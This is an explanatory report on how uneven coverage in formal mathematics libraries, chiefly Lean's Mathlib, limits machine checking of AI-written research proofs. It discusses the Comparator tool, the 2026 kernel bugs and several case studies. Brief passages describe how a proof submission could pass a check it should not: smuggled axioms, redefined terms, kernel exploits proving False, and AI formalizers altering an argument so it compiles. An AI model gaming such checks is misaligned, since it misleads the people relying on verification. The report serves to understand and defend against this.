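# How formal proof libraries limit the checking of AI proofs at the research frontier

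## What a formal check of an AI proof needs from a library

A proof assistant is software that lets people write mathematical definitions and proofs as code and checks every logical step. AI companies now publish research proofs by the hundred, and many come with code for one proof assistant, Lean, as evidence that the argument is right. Lean can check a proof only if every definition and earlier theorem it uses also exists as code. Most authors take that material from large shared libraries, which cover some fields of mathematics thoroughly and others hardly at all.

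Proofs in journals and textbooks are informal, written in prose and formulas that leave out steps the author expects a trained reader to fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer because there are so many steps. Formalization, the work of putting a statement and its proof into this form, used to be very slow. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. In autoformalization, an AI system reads the ordinary mathematical text and writes the formal version. Hales dates its arrival as a practical tool to 2026. In March of that year, the company Math Inc. announced an autoformalization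 of sphere packing in 24 dimensions, about a week after announcing the 8-dimensional case.

### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while he was at Microsoft, and it is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. It is based on type theory, in which every expression has a type, much as a value in an ordinary programming language is a number or a piece of text. A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type.

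Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the full expression of a proof and accepts or rejects it. Users rarely write these expressions out, because another part of Lean, the elaborator, builds them from shorter source code. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, calls the elaborator untrusted by design, meaning that the kernel has to reject a bad expression wherever it came from. The arrangement is attractive for AI proofs because the check does not depend on how a model found its argument.

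A Lean user who has not finished a proof can write "sorry" in place of the missing part. Abramov (2025) shows this with the statement 2 = 2 in *The Math Is Haunted*, a beginner's introduction. Lean then displays no remaining goal, although nobody has proved anything, and "sorry" can close any other goal in the same way. Mathematicians use it as a placeholder while they work out the structure of a long argument.

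According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the blue double tick that an editor shows beside a proved theorem appears even when another theorem it depends on contains the placeholder "sorry". The manual therefore tells users to run a command that lists every axiom behind a result. Lean records each "sorry" as an extra axiom, so the list reveals an unfinished step anywhere below the theorem. A finished proof should show only Lean's three standard axioms: one that treats equivalent statements as equal, the axiom of choice, and a rule about quotients.

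### What Mathlib and the other libraries cover

In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he chose Lean over its rivals mainly because of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017 as a separate library, using parts of Lean's core library. By Hales's count in October 2026, it held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. Human reviewers must approve every contribution.

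A formal library's coverage is how much of the mathematics needed to state and prove a result it already contains. Mathlib's coverage varies a great deal by field. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, a set of slides from Meta, describes it as strong in algebra, with large gaps in differential geometry, which uses calculus to study curved spaces.

Mathlib's foundations in differential geometry are unusually deep, but its coverage stops soon after them. *Differential geometry in Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), a talk by one of the library's maintainers, reviewed the state of the field's formalization in June. Mathlib's definition of a smooth manifold, a space on which one can do calculus, is more general than that of any textbook Rothgang knows. It allows corners, infinitely many dimensions and number systems other than the real and complex numbers. The library also has vector bundles and Lie groups.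 But its treatment of Riemannian manifolds, on which one can measure lengths and angles, was "very basic". Work on curvature and on geodesics (the counterparts of straight lines) was still in progress, and the global theory of differential forms was missing. These are topics from a first graduate course.

Other proof assistants have large libraries of their own, and Lean does not lead on every count. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, compared them:

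- The Archive of Formal Proofs, for the proof assistant Isabelle, had 4.8 million lines and the strongest complex analysis, though about half of its articles concern particular algorithms.
- The Mizar Mathematical Library is the oldest, and with 3.7 million lines it may have been the largest collection of mathematics proper.
- Rocq, formerly Coq, has a much smaller core mathematics library, of 150,000 lines, but its users formalized two landmark proofs early: the four-colour theorem and the Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups of odd order.

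Freek Wiedijk's page *Formalizing 100 Theorems* tracks which theorems on a list of well-known results have been formalized in each proof system. Isabelle and HOL Light have 95 each, Lean has 83, Rocq has 80 and Mizar has 71. Wiedijk calls the list rather arbitrary and most of its theorems elementary, so the ranking is a poor guide to research mathematics. A strong library in one system also does not directly help users of another, since Isabelle code does not run in Lean. Most AI laboratories write Lean, so Mathlib's gaps matter most for checking their proofs.

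### Definitions, earlier theorems and reviewed meanings

A library supplies the definitions needed to state a theorem. If one is missing, even a simple proof cannot be checked. Stokes' theorem, for example, relates an integral over a region to an integral over its boundary. In a November 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of the Lean community's online forum, a contributor judged that stating the theorem in Mathlib would be harder than proving it. The statement needs differential forms, a derivative that acts on them, orientation, and the fact that the boundary of an n-dimensional manifold is a manifold of dimension n − 1. Mathlib did not yet define differential forms, and the contributor was unsure about several of the other requirements. That same month, Rothgang warned in another thread of the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that without a curvature tensor, even the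 phrase "constant Gauss curvature" was a problem.

A library also supplies earlier theorems to cite. An informal proof can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality by naming it, and a Lean proof can do the same because Mathlib contains the inequality and its proof. If a cited theorem is missing, the author can formalize it first, along with whatever it depends on, but this supporting theory can be far longer than the new argument. It takes less work to assume the missing theorem and prove that the new result follows from it, which gives a conditional formalization.

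A conditional result is acceptable as long as its conditions are clearly stated. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) presents software that directs AI agents to check the proofs of statistics papers in Lean. It reports "verified conditionally" separately from "verified unconditionally" and lists every cited or unproved input as a named hypothesis, so a reader knows exactly which theorems have not been checked. The kernel will not find an error in one of those theorems, or in how the paper applies a theorem that was assumed to hold more broadly than it does.

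The library's remaining contribution is human review. Lean cannot check whether a definition named "manifold" describes what mathematicians mean by a manifold, but Mathlib's reviewers can. According to the Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, experts in the relevant mathematics and experts in Lean both review the code, so that users can trust definitions and theorem statements to be what a mathematician would expect. Someone reading a theorem stated in Mathlib's terms can therefore rely on the library's definitions without checking each one.

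Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how little it takes to go wrong. His example, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), is two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3, then

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but in Lean the set of natural numbers, ℕ, includes 0. When a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, the two sides are equal, so the formal statement is false. It still compiles because Lean checks only that the statement is well formed. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it.

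This slip makes the statement false, so no correct proof of it exists, and anyone who tried to prove it in Lean would get stuck and presumably notice. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Growing Mathlib* mentions a common one that arises because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so that 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose a theorem about natural numbers has the hypothesis that a − b is negative. On paper this means that a is smaller than b. In Lean no a and b satisfy it, so the theorem holds whatever its conclusion, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof even if the theorem looks profound.

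A formal audit of an informal proof includes a comparison of statements as well as the kernel's check. Someone has to confirm that the headline statement, which is the formal version of the main theorem that the Lean code claims to prove, says what the theorem in the paper says. Buzzard's Xena post puts this question first. A Lean expert can usually answer it easily when the statement uses Mathlib's definitions, but it is much harder when the statement rests on thousands of lines of new definitions.

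### Comparing the proof with the statement

Once a trusted statement exists, software can do the rest of the comparison. The standard tool is Comparator. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built it for a series of competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. The person who wants the answer writes a Challenge file, which states the theorem and usually has "sorry" where the proof would go. The person or AI system that claims a proof submits a Solution file, which states the same theorem and gives a proof. A configuration file names the theorems to compare and the axioms that the proof may use.

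According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator* builds both files inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the results in a plain format. It then checks that every definition the theorem's statement uses, directly or through other definitions, is the same in both files. Without this step, a submission could keep the wording of a theorem but change what one of its words means. Next, it rejects any submission that uses an axiom outside the permitted list, which rules out both a leftover "sorry" and a convenient assumption under another name. Finally, it runs the submission through the kernel again. A pass means that the submission proves the same statement as the Challenge file, using only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

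The guarantee holds only if the Challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy. If the challenge is Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, Comparator will compare submissions with that faulty version. The definitions still need to be reviewed, but the tool concentrates that need in one file. If Mathlib already defines everything in the statement, the file may be a few lines long, and a mathematician can read it in minutes. Otherwise, the missing definitions have to go into the Challenge file or its imports, and somebody has to read those too.

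Comparator is weaker still when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. In a hypothetical example from the documentation, a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the solver choose a statement and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended choices are "true" and "false", but a solver could choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, prove that it is equivalent to itself, and pass. According to the documentation, such solutions therefore always need a further verifier, possibly a human.

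### The kernel bugs of 2026

Everything above assumes that the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That assumption failed several times in the summer of 2026. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple process on whole numbers. It contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. The kernel had not checked one argument in a complicated kind of data type, and a malformed expression there yielded a proof of False, from which any statement follows. The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour of the report on July 28, and de Moura published an account on August 1.

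The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator would not have helped. Nanoda, an independently written kernel that exists for this purpose, did not help either, because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug and his proof exploited both bugs. The August release, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), fixed another flaw that could get past Comparator and several that could not. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. One of them overflows a counter and needs a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

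A bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that circulated around the same time had a different cause. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, traces it to a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. The kernel was not at fault. The trick appeared as a fourth entry in the list of axioms, so anyone who followed the manual would have caught it.

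There is some dispute about how much a second kernel helps. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, pointed out that soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura's account reported a batch of newly found kernel mistakes that nanoda did catch, although one of the three September exploits got past nanoda again. In October, de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts nothing inconsistent, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent, though the compiler that builds it could still have bugs.

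These bugs are a separate problem from coverage. A kernel bug casts doubt on whether the proofs the kernel accepts are valid, and one patch fixes it for every field of mathematics. A gap in coverage, such as a missing definition of curvature, means there is no complete formal proof for the kernel to check, and even a perfect kernel would not fill that gap. Missing definitions hinder even honest work, whereas the kernel exploits needed deliberately constructed input. Breitner, who wrote that verified kernel, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

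### The claim under test

If formal checking depends on libraries, and libraries are uneven, then it may be weakest just where a check would be worth most. That worry rests on three premises:

1. Library coverage is thinner at the research frontier than in established mathematics.
2. AI proofs are moving towards the frontier.
3. Flaws in proofs there are more frequent, or harder for experts to see.

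*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* states that most current research cannot be formalized without a prohibitive amount of preparatory work. But Baanen and colleagues list several recent research results that mathematicians formalized on top of Mathlib, including a breakthrough on Ramsey numbers and a theorem of Clausen and Scholze on condensed mathematics. A novel argument in combinatorics may use only definitions that Mathlib has had for years, while a routine one in Riemannian geometry may need a theory that nobody has written, so whether a result is at the research frontier may be a poor guide to whether the library contains what its formalization needs.

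On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 articles that claim new results across a wide range of mathematical disciplines. The company says its models spent an average of three hours on each. An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean, followed in November. Few people will study such proofs closely, so readers will rely more on the machine check. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has worked through the results himself. The library problem would be small if these AI results fell mostly in fields that the libraries already cover well.

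The premise about flaws contains two claims that need different evidence. One could test whether flaws are more frequent by checking many proofs in covered and uncovered fields to the same standard and estimating the error rates. Testing whether they are harder for readers to see requires comparing what experts found with what was actually wrong. The two claims are easily confused, since a field with no reported errors may have careful authors or inattentive readers. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* asserts that even experts miss subtle errors, but does not measure how often. In Wang's experiment, KAPPA checked three published statistics papers in the versions that predate their public corrections. It found the known error in each, at the step named in the correction, and further problems that Wang confirmed by hand. So errors do survive in published proofs, and checking in Lean can find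 them. But three papers with known errors cannot give an error rate, and the experiment does not compare fields that Mathlib covers well with fields that it does not.

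## An audit of what Mathlib has and lacks in statistics

Showing that a theorem is missing from a library is harder than showing that it is there, because a failed search may only mean that the theorem has an unexpected name. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) documents what Mathlib has and lacks for a small part of statistics. Coretto, a statistician at the University of Salerno, directed three AI tools in formalizing five well-known results in Lean and recorded which ingredients Mathlib supplied.

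Two of the results are about the maximum likelihood estimator, the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. The first is that the estimator approaches the true value as the sample grows, and the second is that its error, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution. The other three are a rule for differentiating under an integral sign, the delta method (which uses the error in an estimated distribution to find the error in a quantity computed from it), and an error bound for the LASSO, a regression method that can handle more variables than observations. None of these theorems was in doubt. Coretto chose them to show different ways textbook arguments leave conditions unstated, so they are not a representative sample of statistics.

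### How Coretto checked the library

Mathlib changes quickly, so Coretto audited a single version, from February 16, 2026. For each ingredient of his proof, he searched the source code for likely names in several spellings, then searched the comments for the usual English names. He compared the statement of each candidate he found with the one his proof needed.

For each ingredient that Coretto found, a command in one of his Lean files looks up the theorem by name. The file fails to compile against a version of Mathlib that lacks the theorem. No similar check is possible for a missing ingredient, because Lean cannot express the claim that a library contains no such theorem. Coretto could only list his search terms and report that he found nothing, so his negative verdicts are less certain than his positive ones.

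| Ingredient | Verdict, February 2026 | Change by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak convergence of probability measures | Present | |
| Tightness of families of measures | Present | |
| Convergence in distribution of random variables | Present | Definition generalized |
| Continuous mapping theorem | Present | |
| Slutsky's theorem | Present | Restated for the new definition |
| Slutsky's theorem, with the limit given as a law | Missing packaging | Available |
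| Strong law of large numbers | Present | |
| Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds | Present | |
| Maximal inequality over many coordinates | Missing assembly | |
| Central limit theorem | Missing mathematics | Added |
| Uniform law of large numbers | Missing mathematics | Still missing |
| Empirical processes, Donsker theorems | Missing mathematics | |
| Covariance concentration for random designs | Missing mathematics | Still missing |
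| Measurable selection of an estimator | Missing mathematics | |
| General theory of M- and Z-estimators | Missing mathematics | |

The seven ingredients Mathlib had belong to general probability theory. Its only module for statistics proper defined Bayes risk and minimax risk, two ways of scoring a decision procedure. Contributors had closed two of the eight gaps by October, and Coretto warns that any claim about what the library lacks soon goes out of date.

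### Three kinds of gap

Coretto calls a gap "missing assembly" when the library has all the ingredients and the result is a short combination of them. His example comes from the LASSO bound, which needs to know how likely it is that the largest of p random sums exceeds a threshold ε. Mathlib already had Hoeffding's inequality, which answers the question for one sum. The probability that at least one of p events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if each sum has n independent terms whose spread a constant c controls, the answer is at most

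2p · exp(−ε² / (2nc)).

The Lean proof is about 45 lines long. According to a comment in the code, the paper had reported this inequality as missing infrastructure, and the audit corrected that error.

"Missing packaging" means that the library has the result, but not in a form the new proof can use. Mathlib gained a definition of convergence in distribution for random variables on October 29, 2025. In the February version, the limit had to be a random variable on the same probability space as the sequence. Statisticians usually specify only the limit's law, such as a normal distribution with a given variance, and the space may have no random variable with that law. For example, every random variable on a space with a single point is constant, so none is uniformly distributed on [0, 1].

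Coretto therefore wrote his own definition and proved the versions of Slutsky's theorem that he needed, which let him multiply a sequence that converges in distribution by one that converges to a constant. The file is about 290 lines long, more than six times the length of the assembly proof, even though Mathlib nominally included the theorem. In an earlier version of the project, he had left these steps as "sorry". By October, Mathlib had changed its definition so that a law can serve as the limit, and another team formalizing asymptotic statistics had written a third definition. A theorem proved for one definition does not apply to another until somebody proves how the two are related.

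The remaining kind, "missing mathematics", covers results that are absent from Mathlib in any form. Filling such a gap means writing new supporting theory, which can take far more work than either of the files above. Coretto mostly avoided that work. He assumed the central limit theorem as a named hypothesis, which makes his result on the estimator's normal distribution a conditional formalization. He replaced the uniform law of large numbers with a simpler lemma, which he proved in one dimension and under a stronger assumption about how steeply the functions vary.

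Someone who assumes a missing result may state it so weakly that it is trivially true, as happened in an earlier version of the LASSO case. That version contained two unproved bounds on the probability that a condition fails. In one of them, for fixed n and p, the probability was at most c₁/p for some constant c₁. This is true of every probability, since c₁ can equal p. The file compiled, and Lean flagged only that the two proofs were missing. Coretto noticed the problem by reading the statements, and rewrote them so that the constants are fixed in advance.

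### A gap at a weak step in a textbook proof

One piece of mathematics missing from Mathlib was needed at a subtle step in the standard proof that the maximum likelihood estimator is asymptotically normal. Textbooks expand an equation around the true parameter value θ₀, which produces an average of second derivatives at a point θ̃ₙ between θ₀ and the estimate. Proofs commonly state that this average converges "by the law of large numbers".

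The law implies that the average converges at each fixed θ. But θ̃ₙ depends on the data and moves as the sample grows, and convergence at every fixed point does not imply convergence along a moving one. For example, let fₙ equal 1 at 1/n and 0 everywhere else. At any fixed θ, fₙ(θ) tends to 0, but fₙ(1/n) is always 1. Coretto proved in Lean that the inference can fail in this way. Mathlib still lacks the usual fix, a uniform law of large numbers, which controls the average at all nearby points at once.

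This does not make any textbook theorem false, because the theorems' hypotheses are strong enough to justify the step, and the repair is classical. Coretto counted 32 conditions across the five cases, excluding three that only Lean's encoding requires. The cited sources state 22 of them and presuppose nine. The remaining condition is this obstruction, and none of the four references he checked for that case states it.

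Coretto's final theorem assumes that the average converges, so the kernel's check of that theorem alone would not have exposed the difficulty. His attempt to prove the convergence revealed it. This is a single case, and the proof turned out to be sound.

### Missing definitions and missing small lemmas

Coretto could at least state his theorems, but gaps in Mathlib sometimes prevent even that. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems in 13 areas of mathematics, mostly from textbooks, to test how well AI systems write Lean proofs. They stated 298 of the problems in Lean and set the other 23 aside because of these gaps.

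One problem they describe, from a textbook on Riemannian geometry, concerns a curved space whose Ricci curvature is at least (n − 1)k everywhere. If some ball in that space has exactly the volume of a ball of the same radius in the model space of constant curvature k, then the curvature must be k throughout the ball. Stating this requires definitions of sectional curvature, Ricci curvature, geodesic balls, Riemannian volume and the model spaces, many of which Mathlib lacked. It also lacked the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which compares the volumes of balls in the two spaces and is used in a standard proof. An author can assume a missing inequality as a hypothesis, as Coretto did with the central limit theorem, but this hypothesis has to be written in terms of curvature and volume, so even a conditional formalization is impossible until someone defines them.

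Numerical analysis, the study of how accurately computers calculate, is another mature subject that Mathlib barely covers. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, searched roughly 182,000 Mathlib theorems and lemmas by keyword and read the hits. Only 13 concerned finite precision, conditioning, stability or the convergence of numerical methods, and all 13 were in two files. Another 104 Mathlib declarations concern matrix algorithms in exact arithmetic, but these count as coverage only if the proof being checked doesn't have to deal with rounding errors. Other proof assistants have a similar shortage. The same search found 12 relevant entries out of 1,040 in Isabelle's archive and 19 relevant packages out of 593 for Rocq.

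Mathlib also has gaps in subjects it covers well. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MathlibLemma*, looked for "folklore lemmas", small facts that mathematicians use without comment but that are missing from the library. They gave existing Mathlib files to a language model and asked it what was missing. Other AI modules then discarded statements that looked false, repaired the Lean code and attempted proofs. This produced 4,028 statements that Lean accepts as well formed, 1,506 of them with checked proofs. Mathlib's reviewers have accepted a small selection.

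These figures do not estimate how many lemmas Mathlib lacks, since a model can keep proposing lemmas for as long as someone runs it. Some of the statements are also wrong. In a sample of those without proofs, only 78% were mathematically sound. But the difficulty is familiar to people who formalize mathematics. Liu and colleagues cite Terence Tao's experience with a recent theorem in combinatorics, where the interesting parts were comparatively easy to formalize and the "technical obvious steps" took longest. An AI prover that cannot cite such a step from the library has to prove it within a larger proof, which gives it more chances to fail. Many of these gaps resemble Coretto's missing assembly. Each takes little work to fill, but a long proof may require filling dozens.

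### Counting coverage by subject

There appears to be no systematic count of how much of each mathematical subject Mathlib covers. One can count its theorems in each area, but there is no agreed total to compare them with. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring this in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They read the 207 papers that this leading journal published between 2020 and mid-2026, excluding retractions and corrections, and rated how hard it would be to state each main theorem in Lean. A rating of 1 means that Mathlib already has every definition needed, and 5 means that formalizing the definitions would be a major research project.

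| Rating | Papers | Share of all papers | Statements formalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 19% | 36 |
| 2 | 37 | 18% | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 27% | 3 |
| 4 | 44 | 21% | none |
| 5 | 30 | 14% | none |

The team then wrote 50 of the statements by hand over ten months, adding definitions to Mathlib as they went. They formalized 8 of 13 papers in combinatorics and 20 of 50 in number theory, but only 8 of 54 in algebraic geometry, 3 of 27 in differential geometry, 2 of 29 in partial differential equations, and none of the 16 on Lie groups and other topological groups. These shares are a rough guide to coverage, because the team began with the easiest statements while also trying to include many subjects. Writing habits also matter, since mathematicians working on differential equations may not specify which of several meanings of "solution" they intend, and that would slow formalization even with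 a complete library.

The ratings apply to the theorems' statements, not to their proofs. Some of the theorems on finite groups are elementary to state, but their proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups, whose own proof takes up more than ten thousand pages. Even so, 40 of the 50 statements had accepted Lean proofs by October 2, less than seven weeks after the team put them on a public leaderboard. An AI system called Axiom Prover had proved all 40. There was no limit on computing power or human help, but the result suggests that missing theorems are becoming a smaller obstacle than missing definitions.

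Browning and colleagues also had AI models audit the 50 statements after human reviewers had approved them. Seven theorems turned out to be false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The audits found mistakes in the team's formalization of another eleven. Nobody can check a theorem this way until Mathlib has the definitions needed to state it.

### Whether coverage is thinner at the frontier

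Mathlib's coverage is probably thinner at the research frontier than in textbooks, but the frontier evidence comes from a single journal of pure mathematics. Yuan and colleagues could state 93% of their textbook problems, whereas just 19% of the *Annals* theorems could be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions alone. Including the *Annals* papers rated 2 raises that share to 37%. The comparison exaggerates the difference because Yuan and colleagues chose their own problems and could add definitions where necessary.

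Whether Mathlib has the definitions a proof needs seems to depend at least as much on the subject as on how close the result is to the research frontier. Most of the gaps in statistics, numerical analysis and Riemannian geometry are in textbook material, while many recent theorems in combinatorics need only definitions that Mathlib already has.

Even within one subject, coverage can be partial. *Towards a Bridge Layer Between Bibliographic and Formalized Mathematical Knowledge* (2026) reports that 23 of 50 statements had been formalized for multi-graded Proj schemes, a construction in algebraic geometry, and 44 of 45 for a theory of dilatations. Of the results that Coretto's proof of asymptotic normality relies on, Mathlib had the strong law of large numbers in February, but it had Slutsky's theorem in the wrong form and had no central limit theorem. A proof's field is therefore only a rough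 guide to whether Mathlib has what the proof needs.

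## Two AI counterexamples, one cheap to check and one costly

Between May and July 2026, Kevin Buzzard examined formal proofs of two counterexamples that OpenAI's models had found. One answers a question of Alexander Grothendieck in algebraic geometry, and its proof is 1,076 lines of Lean. The other disproves a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and its complete formal proof is 1.2 million lines long. Mathlib already defined everything in the statement of the Grothendieck counterexample, but the proof of the Erdős one depends on global class field theory, a large body of number theory that Mathlib lacked.

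### Grothendieck's question

By Lagrange's theorem, if a finite group has n elements, then multiplying any element by itself n times gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same is true of finite group schemes, which are groups defined by polynomial equations. The equation x² = 1 defines one, because the product of two solutions is again a solution. It has two solutions in the integers, one in the field with two elements, and four in the integers modulo 8 (1, 3, 5 and 7). The order of this group scheme is always 2, because algebraists determine it from the equation, not by counting solutions. Squaring any solution gives the identity, 1, so the order "kills" the group scheme. Lagrange's theorem relies on counting elements, so it does not settle whether the order kills every finite group scheme.

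Schoof (2017), in *Is a finite locally free group scheme killed by its order?*, reviews the cases in which the answer is yes. It is yes if the equations are over a field, and Pierre Deligne proved in 1969 that it is also yes if the group is commutative. Schoof had settled another case himself, and Torti added one more in *Lagrange's theorem for a class of finite flat group schemes*. A counterexample therefore had to be non-commutative and over a ring in which some nonzero element has a power equal to zero.

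The counterexample could still be small. As Schoof explains, the problem reduces to group schemes that can be described completely by a few tables of ring elements. For a group scheme of order 4, the two largest tables have 64 entries each. Someone who has found the right ring and entries can verify the counterexample largely by algebraic calculation.

### A check that took five minutes

In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard writes that on July 11 a correspondent he calls Akhil sent him a 12-page PDF and told him that Sol, a new OpenAI model, had found a counterexample. Buzzard replied that he was not reading informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later Akhil had one, written by Anthropic's model Fable.

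Buzzard first skimmed the 1,076 lines for anything malicious, because Lean is also a programming language and a Lean file can delete other files. He then confirmed in less than five minutes that the theorem's statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted the existence of a counterexample, and that the proof compiled. He now knew, without having read the argument, that there is a group scheme of order 4 that 4 does not kill.

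Mathlib's reviewed definitions made this speed possible. The statement describes these group schemes algebraically, as Hopf algebras, and Buzzard could trust Mathlib's definition of a Hopf algebra.

The check confirms the theorem, but not that the proof in the PDF is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can change the meaning of an argument to produce code that compiles. Fable may have followed Sol's text faithfully or repaired a mistake in it. The difference hardly matters for knowing whether a counterexample exists, but it does matter for measuring how often AI-written proofs are wrong, because a successful formalization can conceal an error in the original.

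### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles with a common side. For large n, Erdős took a square grid and scaled it so that a very common distance became 1. This gives about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs for some constant c. As n grows, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

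On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at unit distance. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Will Sawin soon obtained an explicit exponent of 1.014114, while the best known upper bound is still of order n^(4/3).

Morrison outlines the construction in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. It starts from a number field, which extends the rational numbers by roots of a polynomial. Each element of the field can be represented as a list of f complex numbers. Suppose the field contains many elements u whose f coordinates all have absolute value 1. Adding such a u to another element moves every coordinate by a distance of exactly 1. Keeping only the first coordinate of each element in a suitable finite set then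 gives a set of points in the plane with many pairs one unit apart.

To beat the grid by a fixed power of n, the number of elements u has to grow exponentially with f, while the number of points grows at most exponentially. For this, the proof uses an infinite class field tower, a sequence of ever larger number fields in which each extends the one before in a tightly controlled way, so that their integers do not become too thinly spread. Number theorists have known since the 1960s that such towers exist, but the proof needs global class field theory.

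OpenAI's announcement came with testimonies from mathematicians who had seen the argument early and checked it. Nine of them also published a shorter, human-verified version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Buzzard knew many of the people who had endorsed the result and wrote for the Xena Project that he trusted "a few" of them. He asked whether anyone had formalized the counterexample in Lean, and at that point nobody had.

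### A formal proof that assumed two theorems

Six days after the announcement, the company Logical Intelligence told Buzzard that its system, Aleph Prover, had formalized the whole paper. The company's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), dated May 28, describes a conditional formalization of 33,087 lines. The company started with around 30 assumed theorems and reduced these to two that Mathlib did not have.

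Both assumptions are about the group G of symmetries of a class field tower. Let d be the smallest number of elements that generate G, and let r be the number of relations needed among them. The Golod–Shafarevich inequality implies that if G is finite and nontrivial, then

d² < 4r.

Shafarevich's bound limits r to d plus a constant that depends on the field at the bottom of the tower. OpenAI's proof starts from a cubic field, for which the bound is r ≤ d + 2. A finite tower would then require d² < 4d + 8, which is false for d ≥ 6, so the tower is infinite for any such d. The proof also imposes extra relations on G, so it needs a larger d, but it relies on the same contradiction.

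Lean had therefore confirmed that Erdős's conjecture is false if these two theorems hold exactly as the code states them. The check covers everything new in OpenAI's argument, including the geometry and its use of the two theorems, since a Lean proof can apply a theorem only after establishing its conditions. It does not cover the proofs of the two theorems, but both theorems are textbook results about 60 years old, and few number theorists would have doubted them.

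The greater danger was that Aleph Prover had copied the assumed theorems incorrectly. Buzzard found errors in its first statements of them, which the system corrected in a second round. Such a mistake can invalidate the whole check. If the system omitted a term from Shafarevich's bound, for instance, the assumption might be false, and Lean would still accept whatever followed from it. Logical Intelligence also ran Comparator with two kernels, but neither Comparator nor a kernel can check an assumption against a textbook. Five outside reviewers and three of the company's mathematicians helped check both the assumptions and the main statement.

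A second team, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), independently formalized the Erdős disproof with the same two assumptions. Their paper, *Beyond the Library*, describes the 14,831-line formalization, which they produced with their system Theo. Their policy is that Theo should prove what a paper proves and assume only what it cites, much as a journal referee does not recheck every cited theorem. They applied Theo to seven research papers. Two of the resulting formalizations needed no assumptions, and four assumed two or three outside results each.

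The seventh, for a combinatorics paper by Pham from STOC 2025, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, assumed a step of the paper's own proof. Theo had been unable to prove this step, a bound that both main theorems depend on. It then traced its failure to the published proof of the bound, which uses a lemma that is false as stated. Theo produced a counterexample that Lean checked, and experts confirmed the gap. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues stress that the paper's theorems may still be true. A reader told only that Theo had formalized the paper subject to one assumption could easily miss that the assumption was the step in doubt. In the Erdős case, both assumptions were older results that had no bearing on whether the new argument was right.

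### Three weeks to supply the missing theory

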